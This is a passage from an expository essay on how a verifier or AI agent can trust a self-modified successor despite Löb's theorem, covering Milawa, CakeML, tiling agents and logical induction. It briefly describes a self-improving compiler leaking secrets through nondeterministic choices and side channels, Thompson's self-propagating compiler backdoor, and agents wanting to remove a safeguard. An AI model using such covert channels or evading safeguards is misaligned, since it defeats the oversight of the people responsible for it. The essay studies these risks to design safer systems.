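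Gadsby doesn't take a position on what consistency means, but he credits Aleksandar Ignjatović with a result that shows how little a selector proof has to establish. A theory T that includes basic arithmetic has a selector proof of W's consistency exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(W). When W is T, the implication is "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which any theory can prove. When T is PA and W is PA + Con(PA), PA can't prove the implication, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had each noticed, so PA has no selector proof of W's consistency.

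For the valve, Artemov's result means that PA can prove "for every n, PA proves that the valve stays shut at step n". To conclude that the valve actually stays shut at every step, an engineer has to assume that what PA proves about each step is true. That assumption is a case of uniform reflection for PA. A1 would need the same assumption to approve a successor that uses PA, and Artemov's selector doesn't provide it.

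## Can a verifier be replaced without stronger axioms?

In the example with the two registers, A1 couldn't approve A0 because it had to prove that A0's conclusions would be true. A verifier can replace its own proof checker without proving that much. It only has to prove that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a statement, the old checker would also accept some proof of that statement, though perhaps a much longer one. The axioms and rules of inference then stay the same permanently, and only the program that applies them changes.

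### How Milawa replaces its proof checker

Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built for his doctorate, works this way. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) outlines the method, and *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) gives a fuller account.

Milawa's core, or kernel, is 1,700 lines of Lisp code. The first 800 lines are a proof checker, which tests each step of a proof against a few basic rules. The rest handle commands, such as defining a function or checking a theorem. One command, *switch*, replaces the proof checker.

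The basic rules make the checker simple but the proofs very long. For example, turning "A or B" into "B or A" takes three lines:

1. A ∨ B. This is given.
2. ¬A ∨ A. A basic rule allows this for any A.
3. B ∨ A. This follows from lines 1 and 2 by a rule called cut, which goes from X ∨ Y and ¬X ∨ Z to Y ∨ Z.

Davis wrote a second checker, Level 2, that accepts this as a single step, along with 25 other shortcuts. Before the kernel will switch to Level 2, it requires a proof of what Davis and Myreen call the *fidelity claim*:

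*For every x, if the new checker accepts x as a proof, then there is a p with the same conclusion that the original checker accepts as a proof.*

To prove this for the shortcut above, Davis defined a function that takes a proof of A ∨ B and adds lines 2 and 3. He then proved that the original checker accepts the result whenever it accepts the proof of A ∨ B. With a function like this for every shortcut, any Level 2 proof can be expanded into a Level 1 proof. Nobody has to carry out the expansion, because the kernel has already checked a proof that it would work.

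The fidelity proof for Level 2 is 1.7 gigabytes. Once the kernel has checked it, later proofs can use Level 2's shortcuts, which makes it practical to prove the fidelity claim for Level 3, and so on up to Level 11. The Milawa website describes this as a chain in which A verifies B, B verifies C, and each accepts only formulas that A could have accepted. By Level 11, the checker is a theorem prover, and one proof step can be a series of search tactics.

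Davis and Myreen measured the effect by proving the same lemma at each level. The table shows some of the results, with proof size measured in conses, the pairs from which Lisp builds its data.

| Level | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Construction failed after using more than 25 GB of memory | None |
| 2 | 8,289 million conses | 8.7 hours |
| 6 | 426 million conses | 46 minutes |
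| 9 | 129 million conses | 7 minutes |
| 11 | 27 million conses | 3 minutes |

The fidelity claim doesn't require the new checker to be useful. A checker that rejected every proof would satisfy it, just as a guard that refused every action would keep the water tank safe.

### Why Löb's theorem doesn't block the switch

Here □₁P means that Level 1 accepts a proof of P, and □₂P means that Level 2 does. The fidelity claim is that □₂P → □₁P for every P. It compares what the two programs accept and doesn't imply that P is true. Löb's theorem limits what the kernel can prove about a different formula, □₁P → P.

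The difference is clearest if the new checker is an exact copy of the old one. The fidelity claim is then □₁P → □₁P, which is trivial to prove. So a verifier can always approve a copy of its own checker, even though it can't prove that what the copy accepts is true.

Davis notes that the method doesn't rely on a prover's claim that "I never lie". Milawa's advanced tactics helped find the proof of their own reliability, but the proof counts as evidence because the simple checker at the bottom of the chain can check it. Each new level must also match Level 1, not just the level before it, so small departures from the original logic can't build up.

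However, the people who rely on the switch still have to assume that the axioms are sound, not just consistent. Suppose a kernel uses PA plus the negation of Con(PA), the earlier example of a consistent but unsound theory. Its false axiom says that PA proves a contradiction. Since the theory contains all of PA's axioms, it can prove that it also proves a contradiction, and therefore that it proves every sentence. The kernel could use this to prove the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts everything, including 0 = 1. If that checker replaced the kernel, it would accept any claim of safety.

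This can't happen if the axioms are sound, because then every fidelity claim the kernel proves is true. The kernel never has to state or prove that its axioms are sound, but its users need some reason to believe they are.

Users also can't use the switch command to change the kernel's axioms, its rules for accepting new definitions, or its requirement to prove the fidelity claim. That claim is about a mathematical definition of the new checker, but the computer runs a Lisp program. To make sure the two match, the kernel produces both from the same text and prevents users from redefining its own functions.

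### Proving the kernel correct

Since the switch command can't repair a mistake in these fixed parts, they need a separate proof. Davis and Myreen used HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, to prove three things:

- Milawa's logic is sound.
- The kernel's code follows that logic.
- Jitawa, a Lisp system they built to run Milawa, executes the kernel correctly on a model of an x86 processor.

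Together these imply that, whatever the input, Milawa either stops with an error message or prints only statements that are true according to the formal meaning of its logic. The theorem covers every possible use of the switch command.

A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy this theorem, so they also ran Milawa through all its levels on Jitawa. The run took five days and finished without an error.

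The project took about four person-years. It uncovered two minor bugs in the kernel, though apparently neither could have led to a proof of a false statement. Davis had deliberately made the kernel simple, and many careful people had already read the code.

The soundness proof uses higher-order logic, which is stronger than Milawa's own logic, so it doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem. The stronger axioms serve only as outside evidence for Milawa's logic, and the kernel can switch checkers without them.

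As with seL4, the trusted base still includes the prover and the assumption that the processor matches its model. Davis and Myreen also trust the operating system and their own definition of truth in Milawa's logic.

### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler is easier to replace than a proof checker because it doesn't act on proofs. It only has to produce machine code that behaves like the source program, and a proof can show directly that it does.

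CakeML is a programming language with a verified compiler that has compiled itself. According to CakeML's website, its developers did this inside higher-order logic, starting with the compiler as a mathematical function. A tool translated this function into a CakeML program and proved that the two behave the same way. The verified part of the compiler that generates machine code then compiled the program, producing a machine-code file that provably implements the compiler.

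Let S be the compiler's source code and B₀ its verified machine code, and let each Bₙ₊₁ be the result of running Bₙ on S. Then Bₙ is correct for every n.

*Start.* B₀ behaves as S specifies.

For the inductive step, suppose Bₙ behaves as S specifies. Then Bₙ is a correct compiler, so Bₙ₊₁, which it produces from S, also behaves as S specifies.

By induction, every version is correct. But if S never changes, neither does the compiler's behaviour. To improve it, somebody has to write new source code, perhaps with better optimisation, and prove that it is also a correct compiler. The same induction works as long as each new version comes with such a proof. All the proofs can use the same axioms. The proof checker examines each one before the next round, so nobody has to approve in advance whatever a later proof might show.

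Self-compilation without a proof can be dangerous, as Ken Thompson explained in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. An attacker could alter a compiler so that it adds a back door whenever it compiles a certain program, and adds the same alteration whenever it compiles itself. The attacker could then remove both changes from the source code, and every later version of the compiler would still add the back door. CakeML's proof is about the machine code itself, so it rules out this attack on CakeML's compiler. The attack could still affect the software that checked the proof.

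*Cakes That Bake Cakes* (Sewell, Myreen and colleagues, 2023) extends CakeML so that a running program can compile and run new code. One use is Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light, whose users add their own proof-finding programs as they work. The project took a long time because the compiler had more than 30 stages and the proofs had to allow for new code arriving at any time. The machine model still leaves out memory permissions and the processor's caches, so the code that prepares new instructions to run safely is unverified.

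### Chlipala's test problem for AI safety

The computer scientist Adam Chlipala, who builds verified compilers, proposes studying self-improving compilers to learn how to control AI systems that design their own successors. Compilers already help to improve themselves, correctness is clearly defined for them, and experiments on them carry little risk. He wants researchers to build a compiler that can compile itself and uses large amounts of parallel computing to search for better versions of programs. They would have to prove that it is secure as well as correct.

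Chlipala gives two warnings about the specification. The first is about nondeterminism, which here means that the specification allows more than one output. A compiler needs this freedom because a program has many correct translations, some faster than others. But the compiler's choices could also leak secrets. Suppose several companies share a compiler. It could translate "double x" as x + x if a rival's code contains a certain password, and as 2 × x if it doesn't. Both translations are correct, so an ordinary proof of correctness would not rule this out, but anyone who knew the trick could learn whether the password was there.

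Chlipala's second warning is about side channels, which are indirect ways for information to escape. Even if the compiler always gives the same output, the time it takes may depend on somebody else's secret. Making the total time constant doesn't fully solve this, because another program on the same machine might observe when the compiler writes to memory.

He suggests defining a set of acceptable behaviours, each fully determined by information that doesn't need to be secret, and letting the system choose one. The system can still find a design that nobody expected, but once it has chosen, it can't use later choices to send messages. This seems a good way to leave room for improvement, though somebody still has to think of every channel that matters. For example, if the specification doesn't mention time, a proof can't show that the compiler's timing is safe.

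When a reader raised the Löbian obstacle, Chlipala replied that developers can choose one formal system of deduction at the start and keep it. Every later program must come with a proof in that system, or at least a proof that such a proof exists. Nobody then has to introduce a new system or prove it consistent.

That works for his compilers, because their specifications are about how programs behave. But the second option, like Milawa's switch, requires the original axioms to be sound, because an unsound theory can prove that a proof exists when there isn't one.

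### From the Gödel machine to statistical tests

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more ambitious design, the Gödel machine. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, environment, goal and program. While one part of the program acts, another searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search, but only after proving that rewriting now would serve its goal better than continuing to search.

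Proving that a change will be beneficial is much harder than proving Milawa's fidelity claim. The proof needs a good model of the environment, which is hard to justify, and it also has to cover what the new program will do later. If the new program will rewrite itself whenever it finds a suitable proof, the machine seems to have to prove that such proofs lead to good results, which would bring back the Löbian obstacle.

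More recent systems use test results instead of proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, has a coding agent modify its own code and evaluates the new versions on programming tasks. This is far more practical than searching for proofs, but a good score on some tasks doesn't guarantee a good score on others.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an attempt to add a statistical guarantee. Its agent, SEA, is built around a language model that never changes. SEA can change the software around the model, such as its tools, and how it steers the model, but each change has to pass a statistical test.

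The agent looks at its results after every round, which makes ordinary tests unreliable, because even a useless change will often pass if testing stops as soon as the results look good. An *anytime-valid* test remains reliable however often the results are checked. One kind tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the change is an improvement, at odds that would be fair or worse if it weren't. If the change is no improvement, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The agent can therefore check as often as it likes and accept the change if the total reaches £20.

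Errors can still accumulate over many changes. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing, an agent that tries 100 of them will accept about five. SEA therefore divides a fixed error budget among the tests, an approach borrowed from the earlier Statistical Gödel Machine.

In an experiment on 52 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, the system solved 28 with the language model GLM 5.2 and 34 with a GPT model. A version whose added mechanisms deliberately did nothing solved 24 and 29, respectively. These gains are small and come from single runs, so chance could account for some of the difference. The choice of language model mattered more than the added mechanisms.

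The certificate also guarantees less than its name suggests. Many of the theorems behind it assume that the tasks and the method of evaluation don't depend on the agent, but an agent that changes itself can influence both. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* leaves open whether the guarantees still hold in that case. Even if they do, the tests in this experiment checked whether the agent solved more programming tasks, and an agent can get better at those without becoming safer.

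### A checker that proves more

Under Milawa's method, Level 11 can't prove anything that Level 1 couldn't prove with enough time and memory. Suppose a kernel uses this method with PA, and somebody offers it a new checker that also accepts Con(PA) as an axiom. The new checker accepts a one-line proof of Con(PA), so the fidelity claim implies that PA proves Con(PA) too. If PA is sound, this is false, so PA can't prove the fidelity claim. The kernel has to reject the new checker, even though nearly all mathematicians would agree that its extra axiom is true.

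The kernel would also reject a checker that accepted the negation of Con(PA), for the same reason. The fidelity claim protects the kernel from false axioms by excluding every axiom that would let it prove something new. So however many times the kernel switches checkers, it will never certify the program that opens a valve on finding a contradiction in PA.

This hardly matters for most software if the designers choose a strong enough theory at the start. The proofs about seL4 and CakeML and the soundness proof for Milawa all fit inside higher-order logic. But even a verifier that uses ZFC can't certify the version of the valve program that searches ZFC proofs. To certify it, somebody would have to add an axiom, and a proof in ZFC can't show that the new axiom is true.

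## Can an agent trust a successor that reasons from the same axioms?

Milawa can replace its proof checker because it never has to prove that the statements a checker accepts are true. An agent that acts only when it can prove that its action achieves a goal has a harder task when it builds a successor. In the example with the two registers, the parent had to prove that its successor would never find a proof that 3 × 5 = 12. Löb's theorem made this proof impossible because both agents used PA.

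Since 2013, researchers have tried several ways around this. Some keep the proofs but change what the parent has to prove about its successor, while others replace proofs with probabilities. Both approaches have to avoid making an agent trust its successors too easily, because it may then leave everything to them.

### The procrastination paradox

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent whose only goal is to press a certain button at some point, no matter when. At each step, the agent presses the button unless it can prove that it will reach its goal even if it does nothing now. If it does nothing, it runs the same program at the next step and faces the same choice.

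Suppose the agent uses a theory T that contains the axiom "if T proves P, then P" for every sentence P. The agent can then argue as follows:

1. Suppose I do nothing now. At the next step, I will either press the button or do nothing again.
2. If I press it, I reach the goal.
3. If I do nothing again, I will have found a proof in T that I press the button later. Whatever T proves is true, so I reach the goal.
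4. Either way I reach the goal, so I can do nothing now.

The agent does nothing. At the next step it finds the same argument and does nothing again, so it never presses the button.

T is inconsistent by Löb's theorem, so it isn't surprising that T proves something false. But the agent's argument depends only on trust in what its later self will conclude, not on the details of formal logic, so Fallenstein and Soares expect similar trouble in other designs. The Löbian obstacle is useful in this case because it stops an agent that uses ZFC from taking step 3, so the agent presses the button.

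Using a different theory at each step doesn't avoid the paradox. Suppose a program generates an endless list of theories, each of which proves the next one sound, and the agent moves to the next theory at each step. The agent can still make the same argument, so it never presses the button. Every theory on the list then proves a false sentence, so none of them is sound.

Fallenstein and Soares also found a problem with Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only if it can prove that the rewrite is better than continuing to search. If the machine's theory were inconsistent, continuing to search could produce a "proof" in favour of any action, and the machine might happen to choose the best one. It can't rule this out because it can't prove its theory consistent, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing to search.

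### The consistency waterfall

The button argument relies on trusting a claim that something will eventually happen. Safety properties are claims that something never happens, and an endless chain of trust is possible for them. In 2013, Benja Fallenstein described the consistency waterfall, an endless sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next one consistent.

One way to construct such a sequence starts with a list of all possible texts. For each n, the theory Wₙ has all of PA's axioms and one more:

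*If none of the first n texts is a ZFC proof of a contradiction, then Wₙ₊₁ is consistent.*

Each theory's definition refers to the next theory, which Gödel's method of self-reference allows. If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove, by checking each case, that none of the first n texts is a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. So Wₙ proves Con(Wₙ₊₁).

It remains to show that these theories are consistent themselves. The argument assumes that ZFC is consistent:

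1. Imagine that ZFC were inconsistent, and that text number k were the first proof of a contradiction. The extra axiom of Wₖ would then be trivially true, because its condition would fail. So Wₖ would be sound. The extra axiom of Wₖ₋₁ would be true as well, since it says only that Wₖ is consistent. Going back one theory at a time, we would find that W₀ is sound. ZFC can carry out this argument, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then W₀ is consistent".
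2. If W₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could check the contradiction. Together with step 1, this would let ZFC prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent, contrary to the assumption. So W₀ is consistent.
3. W₀ proves Con(W₁). A consistent theory that contains PA can't prove a false sentence of this kind, so W₁ is consistent too. The same argument applies to W₂ and every later theory.

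Suppose the parent with the two registers uses W₀ and its successor uses W₁. W₁ would be inconsistent if it proved that 3 × 5 = 12. The parent can prove that W₁ is consistent, so it can approve the successor. The successor can approve an agent that uses W₂, and so on forever. In the earlier scheme of layered reflection principles, an agent with three layers could have at most three generations of successors.

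The parent can trust its successor about any claim that a finite calculation would refute if the claim were false. Such claims include every safety property of a fully described program, but not "the agent eventually presses the button", because the agent could still press it after any finite number of steps.

Fallenstein and Soares show that some goals about the future can be restated as claims about every step if rewards shrink over time. Suppose pressing the button at step t is worth 1/2ᵗ. The claim "the agent will earn at least 1/8" then becomes "at every step, what the agent has earned plus the most it could still earn is at least 1/8". If the agent does nothing at steps 0 to 3, the most it can still earn is 1/16, which refutes the claim. The agent also has no reason to wait, because pressing the button at step 0 earns 1 and waiting earns at most 1/2.

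The theories are sound only if PA is, and the chain is endless only if ZFC is consistent. If text number k were a ZFC proof of a contradiction, the extra axiom of Wₖ would add nothing to PA, so Wₖ couldn't prove the next theory consistent and the chain would stop there. The agents can't prove that ZFC is consistent. If W₀ could, it could use the argument above to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. Each agent can approve its successor, but none can prove that the chain never ends, because that proof requires assuming that ZFC is consistent.

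The outside assumption also has to be stronger if the agents need more mathematics. An agent that needs ZFC for its work could use a waterfall built on ZFC instead of PA, but the same argument would then require a theory stronger than ZFC, such as ZFC with a large cardinal axiom.

### Parametric polymorphism

In the waterfall, each successor's axioms are a little weaker than its parent's. Fallenstein also proposed *parametric polymorphism*, a method that lets every generation use the same axioms. It is named after the programming term for code that works with any type of data.

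The method uses a theory K, which has PA's axioms and a symbol k for a whole number that K leaves unspecified. For every formula F, K also has this axiom:

*If k > 0 and K proves F(k), then F(k − 1).*

This is a reflection principle, but it loses one step each time an agent uses it. If PA is sound, induction shows that K's theorems are true for every value of k.

The proof starts with the case where k is 0. The new axioms are then trivially true because their condition fails, so all of K's theorems are true.

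For the induction step, suppose all of K's theorems are true when k is n. When k is n + 1, the new axioms mean that if K proves F(k), then F(n) is true. This follows from our supposition, so all of K's theorems are also true when k is n + 1.

Suppose an agent controls the water tank and acts only if K proves that its action will keep the tank's level in range for the next k steps. It wants to make a safe change to the level and then hand over to a successor that uses K and follows the same rule. It can argue as follows:

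1. If k is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If k is more than 0, my own action keeps the level in range for one step.
3. My successor will then act only if K proves that its action keeps the level in range for k steps. By the new axiom, its action really does so for at least k − 1 steps.
4. One step and k − 1 steps make k steps.

The parent has proved what its rule requires, so it can build the successor. Löb's theorem doesn't block the proof, because the parent trusts its successor for k − 1 steps, not k. The successor can use the same argument to build another agent, so the chain never ends.

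An outside observer who accepts that PA is sound can conclude that the tank is safe for a million steps, or for any other number. The agent can't draw this conclusion from the same argument, because K can't prove that k > 0. Adding k > 0 as an axiom would make K prove its own consistency and therefore become inconsistent.

The method also works better for some goals than others. Keeping a tank safe divides naturally into steps, so the parent's own step makes up for the one that the axiom loses. With the registers, the goal is a single correct answer. If the successor proves "if k > 0, the answer is right", the parent can conclude only "if k > 1, the answer is right". Another generation back, the condition is k > 2. The guarantee weakens with every generation, much as it did with the layers. Researchers later developed a related method, *model polymorphism*, for higher-order logic.

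### Successors that don't fail sooner

Another approach borrows from programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate.

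Let C be the sentence "both programs cooperate". If PA proves C, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both do. PA can verify this reasoning, so PA proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves C, and the FairBots cooperate.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* tries to do something similar with successors. In its simple model, you can ask a program X only whether it wants some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. X is a *winner* if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. Otherwise X is a *loser*. For simplicity, X can consult an oracle that determines whether PA proves a given sentence.

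X always says yes to chocolate. The table shows four rules it could use to choose a successor.

| X accepts Y if | Result |
|---|---|
| Y has the same source code as X | X is a winner, but it can never improve |
| PA proves that Y is a winner | X is a winner, but it rejects a copy of itself |
| PA proves that if X is a winner, so is Y | X accepts every program, including all the losers |
| PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X | X is a winner and accepts copies of itself and some modified versions |

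The third rule fails because of Löb's theorem. Let Q be the sentence "if X is a winner, so is Y". If PA proves Q, X accepts Y. Winners accept only winners, so if X is a winner, Y is too, which makes Q true. This argument can be formalized in PA for any Y, so PA proves □Q → Q. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves Q, and X accepts Y even if Y refuses chocolate.

The fourth rule counts generations. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. The rule requires a proof that, for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, Y can't either. The argument from Löb's theorem no longer works, because knowing that X accepts Y and can't lose within n steps only shows that Y can't lose within n − 1.

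The proof that X is a winner uses induction and assumes that PA is sound. X can't lose in one step, because it says yes to chocolate. So no successor it accepts can lose in one step either, and X can't lose within two steps. Then no successor it accepts can lose within two steps, so X can't lose within three, and so on.

X accepts a copy of itself because PA trivially proves that X can't lose in fewer steps than X. As with Milawa, the parent only has to compare its successor with itself, without proving that either is safe.

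*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* also mentions a version that Wei Dai, a computer scientist, suggested by email. In this version, X accepts Y if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept too. If PA is sound, X would then have accepted every later program, so they all say yes to chocolate. Dai's rule isn't equivalent to the fourth rule, because at least one program passes the fourth rule and fails Dai's.

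The comparison with X also rules out stronger axioms, as Milawa's switch does. If Y follows the fourth rule but uses PA + Con(PA), X rejects Y because PA can't prove that Y's theory is consistent, and if it were inconsistent, Y would accept every program.

### Trust with probabilities

Löb's theorem is about proofs, so an agent that assigns probabilities to sentences might be able to trust itself more. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz explored this in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They showed that there is a way to assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities, that satisfies this principle:

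*If the probability of P is strictly between a and b, then the sentence "the probability of P is strictly between a and b" has probability 1.*

An agent with these probabilities knows them to any precision short of perfect. Perfect precision would cause a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L has a probability of less than ½". If L's probability were less than ½, the agent would be certain of this, so it would be certain of L and give it probability 1. If L's probability were more than ½, the agent would be certain that L is false and give it probability 0. So L must have a probability of exactly ½. The agent is certain that L's probability is between 0.499 and 0.501, but can't be certain whether that probability is below ½.

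So if a successor uses the same probabilities, its parent can know to any desired precision how confident the successor is about each claim. But Demski and colleagues point out that the system isn't computationally feasible. Fallenstein and Soares say it is also subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and others, 2016) describes a *logical inductor*, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it calculates. A computer can run it, at least in principle. For example, it might give a 10% chance that a distant digit of π is 7 until it has worked the digit out. We can think of each probability as the price of a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true. The prices must be such that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

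This requirement leads to a kind of self-trust. On the assumption that it will give a claim a probability of more than 90% on some later day, the inductor already gives the claim a probability of at least about 90%. If the claim is that a certain action is safe, the parent can rely on its successor's confidence without knowing the successor's reasons. This is an approximate version of the step that Löb's theorem blocked, "if my successor proves that an action achieves the goal, then it does".

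But the theorem guarantees accurate probabilities only in the long run, without specifying how long that takes. Demski and colleagues note that the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an engineer who has to approve a successor today can't conclude from the theorem that today's probabilities are accurate.

### The turn to probabilistic tiling

Logical induction is a theory of belief and doesn't specify which action an agent should choose. Sam Eisenstat proved a limited result about when an agent based on logical induction would trust its own future actions, but its assumptions avoid some difficult questions about decisions.

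Abram Demski and his collaborators have focused mainly on decisions. A set of an agent's properties *tiles* if the agent has no reason to change them. The name goes back to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper. The abstract in that paper's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, creating a repeating pattern.

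Demski and colleagues define trust this way: one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. To trust its successor, an agent no longer has to prove that the successor's conclusions are true.

Most familiar ways of making decisions don't tile in every situation. Suppose a being that perfectly predicts an agent's choices flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average. But an agent that sees heads and considers only what to do next would refuse to pay, so before the flip it would want to rewire itself to pay.

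Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai proposed in 2009, recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before seeing anything. A UDT agent pays the $10 anyway, so it doesn't need to modify itself.

The main theorem in *Understanding Trust* is about the version called UDT 1.0, which chooses a response to one observation at a time. Suppose that in the morning, an agent can rewire itself to take some particular action A in the evening. The theorem makes five assumptions:

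- **Limited self-modification.** Rewiring changes the response to only one other observation and can't force any more rewiring.
- **Fairness.** Rewiring itself to do A is worth the same to the agent as pretending to rewire itself and then doing A anyway.
- **Faith in its later choice.** If the agent leaves the evening choice to a rule that picks the best action, it expects to do at least as well as with the best plan for both times of day.
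- **Coordination.** The evening action that looks best on its own is also best in combination with the best morning action.
- **Knowledge of its own rule.** The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 in the evening, but it needn't know which action that will lead to.

By fairness, rewiring is worth the same as doing A in the evening without rewiring. Doing A can't be worth more than the best plan for both times of day. By the third assumption, letting the rule make the evening choice is worth at least as much as that plan. The last two assumptions imply that the rule will make that choice if the agent doesn't rewire itself. So the agent never strictly prefers to rewire itself.

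This works even if the agent can't predict what it will do in the evening, which matters because a parent usually can't predict every decision of a more capable successor. But the third assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

The coordination assumption excludes real problems too. Suppose an agent must choose red or green twice, and it earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to choose red the other time, UDT 1.0 recommends red this time too, so it may earn only $5. Such an agent would have good reason to modify itself. UDT 1.1, a later version, avoids the problem by choosing all responses together. It has a simpler tiling theorem, but no realistic agent could choose its response to every possible situation in advance.

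A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the third assumption. If the agent's estimate of its later choice is off by at most ε, the agent prefers rewiring by at most ε. The paper argues that for a certain kind of learning agent, the average error and the average preference for rewiring both tend to zero over time. This version adds other assumptions, such as that the chance of each choice in the evening doesn't depend on the choice in the morning. The paper suggests that requiring the agent to explore might make this assumption unnecessary.

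An average is a weak guarantee of safety. If an agent wanted to remove a safeguard at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the average would still tend to zero, because these steps become rarer. But the agent would want to remove the safeguard infinitely many times, and it might need to succeed only once.

Tiling preserves bad properties as well as good ones. An agent that wants to flood the tank could satisfy all five assumptions, and it would then have no reason to become safer. An agent can also do worse over time without changing its goals. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that self-improvement can lower the true score because the agent improves an imperfect measure of it.

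Demski has lost interest in the proof-based approach to tiling. He thinks probabilistic results may be strong enough, and that their solutions look less suspicious. He also thinks maximising expected value better describes how agents behave. He would rather have researchers prove that the whole system has certain safety properties, and that these properties tile, than have an agent prove that every action is safe. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, but he hopes to replace Löb's theorem there with a related result, Payor's lemma.

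These are good reasons to study how agents decide whether to modify themselves. But the probabilistic theorems can't yet replace a verifier, because they show only that an agent won't prefer to change, and they rely on assumptions that no real system is known to meet.

### Was there ever an obstacle?

Another response is that the obstacle was never real. No reasoner can prove that its own logic correctly describes the world, because the symbols of a logic get their meaning from outside it. People can't either, but they still rely on proofs. So an agent must already believe, without proof, that the conclusions of its logic are true. According to this argument, that belief should extend to a successor's proofs, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who finds it.

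Demski objected that the difficulty is deciding to build a successor before seeing the proofs it will act on, since the agent can easily accept a proof once it has seen it. The belief that the logic is sound doesn't help unless it affects this decision. If it does, the agent is really using a stronger logic that includes the belief. It can then trust a successor that uses the original logic, but not one that also has the extra belief, so it can't trust a successor like itself.

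The reply was that the successor's extra beliefs don't matter as long as it acts only on proofs in the original logic. Demski answered that a parent bound by the same restriction can't approve the successor, because it can't prove in the original logic that doing so is safe. He later conceded that he had insisted too stubbornly on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable.

Both sides seem partly right. The designers can program the parent to accept any successor that acts only on proofs in PA. If PA is sound, that successor's actions will achieve its goal. But the parent hasn't proved this, and the designers have assumed it on the parent's behalf.

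If the rule lets an agent leave the button to any successor that follows the same rule, including the permission to pass the job on, then every agent can leave the button to the next one, and none of them ever presses it. This can't happen if the successor must find a PA proof before it acts or passes the job on, but the rule then covers only one generation.

If the designers want the parent to prove that a successor reasoning from PA is safe, they have to give the parent stronger axioms, such as PA plus uniform reflection for PA.

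## What does a stronger axiom give a verifier?

With uniform reflection for PA, a verifier can also prove new facts about programs that have nothing to do with proofs or successors. One such program takes a whole number, calculates its *Goodstein sequence*, and halts if the sequence reaches 0.

To find the sequence, write the number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents as sums of powers of 2 too. Then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in powers of 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the steps are:

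| Number | Base | Written in that base | After raising the base | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 + 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The program halts after five steps. From 4, the sequence begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for an extremely long time. It eventually reaches 0, but the number of steps has more than 121 million digits.

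Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that these sequences always reach 0. *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021) notes that his original version didn't require the base to rise by exactly 1. The proof uses *ordinals*, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after all the whole numbers, followed by ω + 1 and eventually by ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. A decreasing sequence of ordinals can't go on for ever.

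At each step, replace the base with ω. The sequence from 4 then becomes

ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, ω²·2 + ω·2, ω²·2 + ω + 5, …

Raising the base doesn't change the ordinal, because ω replaces the new base just as it replaced the old one. Subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. The ordinals therefore decrease at every step, even while the numbers grow. So the sequence must end, and it can end only at 0.

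### From every case to all cases

PA can prove that the program halts on 3 by going through the five steps, and it can prove the same for any other particular number. But Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA can't prove the single statement that the program halts on every number. If PA proves that a program always halts, there is a limit to how quickly the program's running time can grow as the input gets larger. *Predicatively unprovable termination of the Ackermannian Goodstein process* (2019) describes how to show that the Goodstein program exceeds this limit, by comparing it with a standard way of counting down through the ordinals below ε₀, the first ordinal after ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

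Uniform reflection closes the gap in one step:

1. For every n, PA proves that the program halts on n.
2. For every n, if PA proves that the program halts on n, then it does.
3. So the program halts on every n.
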